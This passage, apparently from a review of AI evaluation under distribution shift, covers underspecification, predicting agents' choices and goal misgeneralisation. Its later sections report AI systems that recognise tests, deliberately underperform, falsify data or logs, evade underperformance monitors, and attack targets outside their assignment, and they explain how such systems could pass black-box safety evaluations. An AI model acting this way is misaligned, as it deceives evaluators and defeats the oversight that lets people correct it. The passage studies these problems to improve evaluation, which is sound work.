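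Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, later found that even under very strong assumptions, including that a small class of rules contains a perfect one, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, nearly all of those examples can be unlabelled and come from deployment.

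A popular approach is to transform the inputs until test and deployment data look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which such a method meets its objective perfectly and the deployment error is still arbitrarily bad. If half of all mail is spam in both training and deployment, for instance, a transformation could group training spam with wanted deployment mail, and wanted training mail with deployment spam. The two distributions would then match exactly, but a classifier that labeled all the training mail correctly would label all the deployment mail incorrectly.

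### Equal scores, different models

So far we have treated the rule as fixed and the world as uncertain. We can also be uncertain about which rule a training procedure will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different rules with about equally good test scores.

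One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data can determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 a day both when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 1.1$ and $D = 1$. At the peak, however, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 0.4% in the second. A perfect fit to the early data may produce either forecast, depending on the value of $D$ from which the fitting program started.

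Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, artificially corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

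| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated images the copies varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones, and a copy's ordinary score gave no reliable indication of its score on corrupted images. The effect was uneven, though. On ObjectNet the copies had almost the same accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A larger model trained on far more data was more accurate throughout and still showed the pattern. (Bigger models did tend to gain on shifted tests about as much as on ordinary ones.)

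Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear genetic predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on British patients. The predictors' ranking on British patients had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on other patients.

They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Every good learner would learn to rely on the ink from those data, so all copies would share the defect. With underspecification, some copies may be fine, but the ordinary test can't show which.

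Later researchers tried to use such disagreement to estimate the error rate without labels. If two copies give different answers on 20% of the deployment inputs, the estimated error rate is 20%. At least one copy is wrong wherever they disagree, but the estimate misses inputs on which both give the same wrong answer. Garg and colleagues found that the estimate was off by an average of about 6 points on natural shifts in ImageNet, but by 21 to 30 points on their four datasets with new kinds of member. Lu and colleagues found that the method systematically underestimated the error, with average misses of 15 to 34 points. They suspect this happened because both copies started from the same pretrained network.

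A test result therefore applies to one particular trained model. If the developer retrains the system, the evaluator's earlier results on unusual inputs may not carry over, even if the new version gets the same test score. She usually can't measure how much those results vary between training runs, because training a large language model fifty times would be far too expensive.

### The relation to the no-free-lunch theorems

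These results resemble the no-free-lunch theorems if we treat the labels of the deployment mail as the unseen cases. Without assumptions, the 1,000 new emails could have any labels, so the filter's error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The theorems also resemble Garg and colleagues' corollary that a method of estimating accuracy which works for one kind of shift will fail for another. Shai Ben-David asked which similarities between tasks are enough for a guarantee in his talk *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (2010).

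But the impossibility result requires only two possible deployments that fit all the evidence and have different error rates. It needs no weighting of labellings, so the objection that Wolpert's average describes a world without patterns doesn't apply to it. In this respect it is closer to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's theorem about data-only learners.

If an evaluator wants only the overall failure rate on the distribution she samples from, she can estimate it by random sampling despite the no-free-lunch theorems. But when deployment differs from the test, even complete knowledge of the test distribution doesn't determine the failure rate in deployment.

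Assumptions about a shift come in degrees. A learner facing all possible targets has no guarantee until someone supplies a prior or a restricted class, but an evaluator who can defend only $B = 50$ still has a guarantee. It is 50 times weaker than if the test and deployment distributions matched, which may be enough. After release, she can also compare the assumed $B$ with usage logs, at least for kinds of input that she logs and that appeared in her test. An agent's actions affect which inputs come next, so to evaluate one she would also need causal assumptions.

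## Predicting an agent's choices in a new environment

We can often predict what a strong chess player will do in a position nobody has seen before. If her opponent leaves a queen undefended, she will probably take it, because she wants to win and understands the rules. An evaluator might hope to predict an AI system's choices in the same way. The shift bounds for classifiers allow any response to an unfamiliar input, but an agent with a known goal and accurate beliefs should avoid choices it expects to turn out badly.

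In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out how much this assumption narrows an agent's possible behaviour. They treat the agent as if it had a model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. A "belief" is any probability that follows from the model. The model only has to reproduce the agent's choices, so they make no claim about what goes on inside the system.

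### Causal models and interventions

The internal model is a *structural causal model*, a list of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from other variables and hidden factors. A medical model might compute a patient's recovery from her treatment, her blood pressure and a hidden factor such as her general fitness, if it wasn't recorded.

An *intervention*, written $do(Z=z)$, replaces the rule for the variable $Z$ with the fixed value $z$ and leaves the other rules unchanged. This is different from observing that $Z$ equals $z$. For example, patients with naturally low blood pressure may also be fitter, which may explain their high recovery rate. If a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure, the group with low blood pressure will include unfit patients, and its recovery rate may change by an amount that data from before the drug don't show.

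Bellot and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the agent's utility, for example whether the patient recovers. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each possible decision in the observed environment. If $P_d$ is the true distribution of all recorded variables after decision $d$, and $\hat{P}_d$ is the distribution under the agent's model, grounding means $\hat{P}_d = P_d$ for every $d$. This assumption might be reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The evaluator also has to know what happens after each decision, so the agent must have tried every decision at least occasionally.

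### Two models that fit the same patients

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximize the number of patients who recover. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. The developer wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The table shows which types recover, first without the second drug and then with it, according to two possible internal models.

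| Patient type | Natural level | Without drug: treatment 0 | Without drug: treatment 1 | Model A, with drug: treatment 0 | Model A, with drug: treatment 1 | Model B, with drug: treatment 0 | Model B, with drug: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
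| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share recovering | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The models agree on everything that happens without the drug, so an AI with either model is grounded and prefers treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The evaluator can't tell which model the AI has from its past behaviour, no matter how many patients it has treated.

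The evaluator can still calculate how far apart the treatments might be. The *preference gap* in favour of one treatment is its expected utility minus the other's, under the AI's model and in the new environment. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure is already at level 1. Treatment 1 cures both types, which make up 40% of patients, and treatment 0 cures only type 4, which makes up 20%. She has no data on how the other 60% respond at level 1, so any of them might or might not recover under either treatment.

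Treatment 1 therefore cures between 40% and 100% of patients with the drug, and treatment 0 cures between 20% and 80%. Setting the lowest value for one treatment against the highest for the other gives the smallest possible preference gaps:

$$\Delta_{1>0} \geq 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \Delta_{0>1} \geq 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8.$$

Model B reaches the first limit. A third model, in which treatment 1 cures all of the other 60% and treatment 0 cures none of them, reaches the second. The gap in favour of treatment 1 can therefore be anything from $-0.4$ to $0.8$. Without any data, it could have been anything from $-1$ to $1$. The AI's behaviour has narrowed the range, but the range still includes positive and negative values, so the evaluator can't rule out either treatment.

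### Weak and strong predictability

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the data. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the evaluator can rule out all decisions but one. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent chooses between two treatments. If it has ten to choose from, weak predictability may be enough for safety, provided the decisions the evaluator can rule out include the dangerous ones.

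Their Theorem 1 covers new environments in which an intervention fixes some variables at known values. The evaluator can rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some other decision is better than the best case for this one. If the AI sees nothing about individual patients, it will avoid treatment $d^*$ when some treatment $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1, Z=1) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, Z=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=0),$$

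where $Y=1$ means recovery. The last term is the share of patients whose response at level 1 is unknown. The left-hand side can't exceed the share of patients who are naturally at level 1. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, that share must therefore be more than half before the evaluator can rule out anything. In the example it is 40%, so no pattern of recoveries would have been enough.

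Suppose instead that 90% of patients are naturally at level 1, and that among them treatment 1 cures 80% and treatment 0 cures 30%. With the drug, treatment 1 then cures at least 72% of all patients, and treatment 0 cures at most $27 + 10 = 37\%$, which assumes it cures everyone in the remaining 10%. A grounded AI that wants patients to recover will choose treatment 1, even though nobody has tested it on patients who take the drug.

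### More data and weaker assumptions

Experience in several environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose the new environment sets every patient's diet and blood pressure to a combination that only 30% of patients have naturally. If the AI is also grounded in a clinic that puts everyone on that diet, and 80% of patients there have the matching blood pressure, the share of patients whose response is unknown falls from 70% to 20%.

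Vague information about a change is much less useful. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure works differently in the new environment, its behaviour in the old one doesn't rule out any choice in the new one, and every preference gap can be as low as $-1$. Bellot and colleagues consider a middle case in which the AI will treat older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1. The AI and the evaluator know this figure but not its cause. For patients at level 1, the limits are $-0.55$ for treatment 1 and $-1$ for treatment 0, both lower than for the drug. The formula for this case isn't tight, so the AI may be more predictable than these limits suggest.

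The evaluator can also assume less about the agent. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the observed probabilities by a total variation of up to 0.1, Bellot and colleagues report limits of about $-0.55$ and $-0.88$ for the second drug. They tried random distributions, which slightly understates the uncertainty. Moving 10% of the probability in the least favourable way gives $-0.6$ and $-0.9$. If the agent notices only utility differences above some threshold, the evaluator can rule out a decision only when an alternative's worst-case advantage exceeds that threshold.

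Bellot and colleagues show that certain assumptions about the causal structure make the bounds strictly tighter. For instance, the evaluator might know that patients whom the drug puts at level 1 respond like patients of the same age who are naturally at that level.

The agent may also have learned to pursue something other than recovery, such as its own notion of healthy-looking test results. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent would count at least 90% of patients who recover as successes, and obtain limits of $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. They present this as a sign that informative bounds are possible even when the goal is uncertain, but their formula, 0.9 times the share of patients observed to recover at level 1 under a treatment, minus 1, can never give a limit above zero. Under this assumption alone, the evaluator can't rule out any decision, because the agent might also count every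 patient who stays ill as a success. She would also need a limit on how many patients who stay ill the agent counts as successes. In the example with 90% of patients at level 1, if the two standards disagree on at most 5% of patients under each treatment, treatment 1 scores at least 67% by the agent's standard and treatment 0 at most 42%, so the prediction still holds.

### Fairness and harm as the agent sees them

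The same method shows how little behaviour reveals about some other beliefs. One definition of fairness asks whether a patient would have done equally well with the same treatment had she belonged to a different group, such as another sex. Suppose 70% of the women recover. The AI's model might imply that none of them would have recovered as men, or that all of them would. The difference in recovery rate that it attributes to sex could therefore be anywhere from $-0.7$ to $0.3$. This range always includes zero, so behaviour can't prove that the AI considers its decisions unfair. Its width is always 1, so behaviour also can't show that the AI considers them nearly fair.

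Behaviour says more about harm. A treatment harms a patient, on the definition Bellot and colleagues use, if she would have been better off with the alternative. Without the second drug, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%. The share who would recover only with treatment 0 is then at most 40%, and it could be zero. If treatment 1 cured 95%, that share would be at most 5%. (In the paper's formula, the chosen treatment's recovery rate stands where its failure rate belongs. As printed, it would give the maximum harm when both treatments cure everyone.)

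### Capable agents must model the world

The evaluator can't predict the medical AI's choices in a new environment because she doesn't know its internal model. Several theorems imply that a sufficiently capable agent must have an accurate internal model, which would seem to help.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. The model becomes exact as the regret falls to zero. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what has changed, so to keep making good decisions, she must know how that treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

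The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices by finding the mixtures of interventions at which its best decision changes. It assumes that the agent's utility function is known and that its decisions don't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves objects.

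If the evaluator knew that the medical AI chooses well under every intervention, she could exclude any model that is wrong about the drug, but whether it does is part of what she wants to find out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy, or way of acting, to every possible shift in its environment, so a test in one environment reveals only one entry in that map.

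*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. A simplified version of the argument uses a door that opens with an unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. We offer the robot two ways to succeed in 50 pushes: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The robot must commit to one with its first action, and a capable robot commits to the likelier one. If it chooses "more than $k$" for small $k$ and switches to "at most $k$" at $k = 35$, the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

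By repeating this for every action and outcome, an observer can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices. For an agent with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent, on all goals of up to $n$ steps, the error in a probability $p$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 7 percentage points. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that observers can learn nothing about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices. In their experiment with a random environment of 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the reconstruction was still accurate on average when the agents did well on most long goals.

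This theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Agents that randomize their choices must still learn their environment, although the reconstruction is less accurate and the failure rate has to be below one half.

An agent needs to know less to be competent at many goals than to be competent under many shifts in its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly for every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The medical AI might know exactly how often high blood pressure and illness occur together and still be wrong about what happens when a drug changes only the blood pressure.

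### Why the goal matters

An accurate world model doesn't determine what an agent will do. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their own method infers the model from a policy and a goal. To predict a policy in a new environment, an evaluator needs both the model and the goal. An AI that knows precisely how each treatment works could use that knowledge to cure patients or to keep the hospital's drug bill low, and its choices in an untested environment would depend on which goal it pursued.

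An evaluator might try to predict an agent's choices by inferring its goal from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a no-free-lunch result that limits this approach. If the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, its behaviour can't be split uniquely into a goal and a method of planning, even if we observe it in every environment. For example, an AI that always cures its patients might be a perfect planner that wants them to recover, or a planner that always picks the worst option for its goal and wants them to stay ill. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that observation alone can't supply.

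That ambiguity is partly harmless for an evaluator who only wants to predict choices. The two explanations of the AI that always cures its patients imply the same behaviour everywhere, so she doesn't have to choose between them. Her difficulty is with goals that lead to the same choices in every tested environment but different choices in others.

### An agent that keeps its skill and misses the coin

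*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such a divergence in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

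Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent remains competent in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In their example, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward during training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Describing the agent's new goal as "go right" is also an inference, because the agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin. They needed further experiments to show that "go right" fits better.

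A score alone can make this kind of failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels with the coin moved. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a player who ignores the coin still often runs into it. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

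Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 would not have predicted the agent's choice, even if we treat a whole level as one decision. If the coin is never in the middle of a level during training, the preference gap between any two decisions can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. If the coin is there in 2% of levels, the lower limit is still no better than $-0.96$. But when the coin was moved in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them everywhere. These agents generalised much better than a worst-case bound guarantees, but their results, unlike the bound, depend on what kind of learner produced the agent.

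Some researchers are trying to change the training objective or to predict how trained agents will behave. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent with nearly the highest possible average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that nearly minimises its largest expected regret can't. In small simulated worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from its training. It tests agents from more than 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each.

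Varying the training levels worked in CoinRun because the researchers knew the coin's position mattered and were able to move the coin. They would have had more trouble with a feature that is the same in every test, such as signs that a test is under way.

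## Systems that behave differently when tested

When a system responds to signs of a test, the evaluator faces a special case of distribution shift. In an ordinary shift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the system. When the email company opens its Lisbon office, for example, the filter may handle Portuguese mail well or badly. But if a system misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, its behaviour depends on the same feature that changes between test and deployment. All its failures then fall on inputs that become more common in deployment, which is the worst case the bound $R_q \leq B R_p$ allows.

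Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, writes such a system's behaviour as $\pi(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of action $a$ given the task $x$ and the regime $r$, which is either "test" or "deployment". The system has to infer $r$ from cues, such as the format of a prompt. The evaluator sees only tasks and actions, and only under the test regime. Santos-Grueiro argues that harder and more varied tests don't solve this problem, because they may carry the same cues.

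### Two systems with the same test results

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by a single author, puts a number on the problem. He compares two systems. One is always safe. The other behaves identically except when a certain condition holds, and then it causes an extra loss of $L$. The condition has probability $e$ in a test case and $d$ in a deployment case. The evaluator has one of the two systems but doesn't know which. She draws $m$ test cases at random, runs the system on them, and estimates its expected loss in deployment. Whatever method she uses, for at least one of the two systems her expected error is at least

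$$\frac{dL}{4}(1-e)^m.$$

Suppose the condition holds in one test case in 100,000 but in a fifth of deployment cases, and the unsafe system fails whenever it holds, so $L = 1$. With 10,000 tests, the chance that none meets the condition is $0.99999^{10{,}000}$, or 90.5%. The bound is then $0.05 \times 0.905 = 0.045$, an error of 4.5 percentage points.

In 90.5% of possible test runs, the two systems give the same results, so the evaluator must report the same estimate for both. If the safe system never fails, their failure rates in deployment are 0 and 20%, so her two errors average at least 10 points. Counting only these runs, her expected error averaged over the two systems is at least 9 points, so it is at least 9 points for one of them. This bound is twice Srivastava's, because his proof counts only whether an estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. The evaluator would need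 about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once.

Garg and colleagues' theorem about unlabelled mail is similar, but there the classifier is known and two deployments fit the evidence, while Srivastava fixes the deployment and finds two systems that fit the evidence.

The condition doesn't have to involve recognising a test. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its maker tests on data with very little snow and then sells to someone in a snowy region. An evaluator who thinks of snow can test the car in it, but it is harder for her to create a test in which a system's actions have real consequences.

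If she chooses her questions instead of drawing them at random, Srivastava's bound is $(eL/4)(1-me)$, which with the same numbers is only about two in a million. He scatters the condition at random over all inputs so that choosing questions carefully doesn't help, since each one has the same small chance of meeting the condition. But a condition scattered this way is also rare in deployment on average, so the unsafe system is hardly worse than the safe one. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a skilled tester could find a condition that is common in deployment. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava also shows that a system could be unsafe throughout deployment while no evaluator with realistic computing power could distinguish it from a safe one by its outputs.

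These results show that such systems are possible, but not how likely they are. Srivastava writes that the results don't imply that typical trained models contain such a condition. An evaluator's conclusion after a clean test depends heavily on how likely she thought the unsafe system was beforehand. If she gave it a 1% chance, 10,000 clean tests in the example lower this only to 0.9%, and she should expect a failure rate of about 0.2% in deployment. If she gave it a 50% chance, the same tests lower this to 47.5%, and she should expect a failure rate of 9.5%.

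### How often models recognise tests

Most evidence about real systems comes from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers count how often this reasoning mentions that the model might be in a test, which they call *verbalised* evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports a rate of 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in audits of its behaviour, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models.

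Rates reported later are higher, though the tests differ. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found verbalised awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. The rate rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

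This awareness can grow without anyone training for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. *Metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, increased in both kinds of test. In one alignment test it increased while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

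Removing examples of evaluation awareness from the training data may not prevent awareness from increasing. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a small training run in which awareness rose even though the researchers had filtered out all examples that showed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the development of Olmo, a family of open models, and finds some awareness even in the base models. Awareness grew during the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example answers, and then stayed stable. In o3, by contrast, it grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

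All these rates depend on what the researchers read. Some developers show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares the full reasoning texts of Claude Opus 4.8 with their summaries. It finds clear awareness in 5.1% of the full texts and 2.6% of the summaries, and weak signs in 53% and 29% respectively. The trend across models can also depend on the measure used. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that verbalised awareness was higher than in recent models on one of Anthropic's measures and lower on another.

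A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic likewise reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it found internal representations that largely distinguish tests from real use.

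Falling rates of metagaming (reasoning about oversight) and misconduct are hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between late capability training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

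### What happens when researchers change the awareness

To measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, researchers often use *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in a model's activations while it runs. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened several patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become stronger during alignment training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". With that pattern weakened, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been improving its test results.

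The effects were smaller in later models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing awareness in that model modestly increased certain forms of misbehaviour. Anthropic reports worrying hints of awareness in Opus 4.8 but again only modest effects on behaviour, and it reaches a similar conclusion about Sonnet 5.

The result can also depend on the direction of steering. In an experiment on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, reported in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness left the model's self-preservation score almost unchanged, while inducing awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper treats the first result as evidence that awareness had not distorted its measurements. But words associated with awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the answers without steering, so there may have been little to suppress. Inducing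 awareness raised that figure to only 5.2%, which seems too small an increase to explain a 17-point fall in the score. Either the model responded to awareness it didn't express, or the steering also changed something else.

Other researchers edit the model's written reasoning. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes experiments on eight open models and four benchmarks. The researchers inserted or removed remarks about being tested, then let the model continue, and its answers changed little. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a contrary finding by the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that verbalised awareness makes open models look safer than they are.

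Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness as a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examines how Qwen3-32B, another open model, responds to requests from a security benchmark. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. For example, a model might comply 60% of the time in the first case, 30% in the second and 45% when it doesn't treat the request as a test. If the first two cases are equally common, removing both kinds of awareness would leave average compliance at 45%, even though each kind had changed compliance by 15 percentage points.

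Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) describes rewriting 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use. Honesty rose by about 5% and deception fell by about 12%. The rewritten prompts may differ from the originals in other ways, so awareness of being tested may not explain the whole change. Still, an evaluator can't correct for awareness by assuming that every test result is too favourable.

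### Deliberate underperformance

A system could hide a dangerous capability by deliberately doing badly when tested for it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A low score is already weak evidence of inability, and the possibility of sandbagging makes it weaker.

In one test from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, the model is told that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in its capability training. In another version of the test, a low score would block deployment. During capability training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version that gave the model a reason to do badly, so the increase seems to have depended on the incentive and not just on the mention of a test.

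*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the written reasoning causes such failures. The researchers used prompts that led models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer. They then replaced each model's reasoning with its own reasoning from a normal run, and the model gave the correct answer in almost every case. This shows that the answer depended on the reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the role of awareness, because the replacement also supplied reasoning that had already led to the right answer.

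Evaluators can sometimes detect underperformance by using a model's internals. Nguyen and colleagues partly uncovered it in Llama-3.3-70B by steering. But OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, seems able to evade monitors built to catch it. This finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

### Tests of dangerous conduct must be safe

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent would steal from a company if it controlled the company's bank account. She can't give an untrusted agent a real account, so she builds a fake one. A test has to limit the harm a system can do, but a useful deployment has to give the system some real power. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a post on LessWrong, calls this difference the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. A system that could recognise the shift might behave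 well in every test and badly afterwards. It is also hard to measure whether a system can recognise it, because the only direct way to find out is to deploy the system, which is unsafe until we know that it won't exploit the difference.

The argument assumes that a system behaves more safely when it suspects a test, which isn't always true. OpenAI's system card describes an AISI test in which Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions excluded internet access more explicitly. It frequently considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in the real world. AISI doesn't know whether it does, and points out that in earlier incidents, models from other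 developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their assignments.

Developers can reduce the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use by making tests more realistic. For Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by trying to draw out misbehaviour, Anthropic added a classifier that checks scenarios for realism and rewrote some scenarios to make them more plausible. Across ten models, both changes lowered the rate of awareness of being tested. Realistic details may not be enough, though. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in a set of open models, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also discusses limiting how much a model learns about evaluations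 during training.

Another response is to take test cases from real use, as OpenAI does when it replays recorded conversations. Astra's reasoning mentioned tests less often in these replays than in Apollo's purpose-built tests. But the model's actions still can't take effect in a replay. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks for Astra, another model simulated the responses of its tools. Recorded cases also show only what people asked earlier systems to do, and people may have trusted those systems with less.

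A third reply is that a system of limited ability may be unable to tell a test from a real environment. *Bounding eval awareness* proposes to check this with a team of human experts. They would work in both test environments and environments with real powers, such as access to the internet and a computing cluster, and try to tell which was which. If the experts fail, a model no more capable than they are would probably fail too. The experts can safely have real powers because, unlike the model, they are trusted.

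Language models are better than people at inferring facts about a text's origin from small details. Under the proposal, the team can therefore train a classifier, built on the model itself, to sort transcripts of their sessions into tests and deployments. This accounts for the model's skill at interpreting evidence. According to the post, the main remaining gap is that the model might look for different evidence than the experts did, and sufficiently superhuman systems can be expected to recognise tests. The post is also based on the assumption that a model acts as a coherent agent that waits for the right moment to misbehave. If a model can take on a harmful character at random, it could misbehave in deployment without recognising that it is deployed.

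A commenter on the post objected that a system may need only one unmistakably real opportunity to do serious harm, and that a small number of sessions can't show how obviously real the most obvious case in a billion deployments will be. If one deployment in a million is unmistakably real, a thousand sessions drawn from the same distribution have about a 0.1% chance of including such a case, while a billion deployments will contain about a thousand of them.

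## How forecasts from tests have compared with deployment

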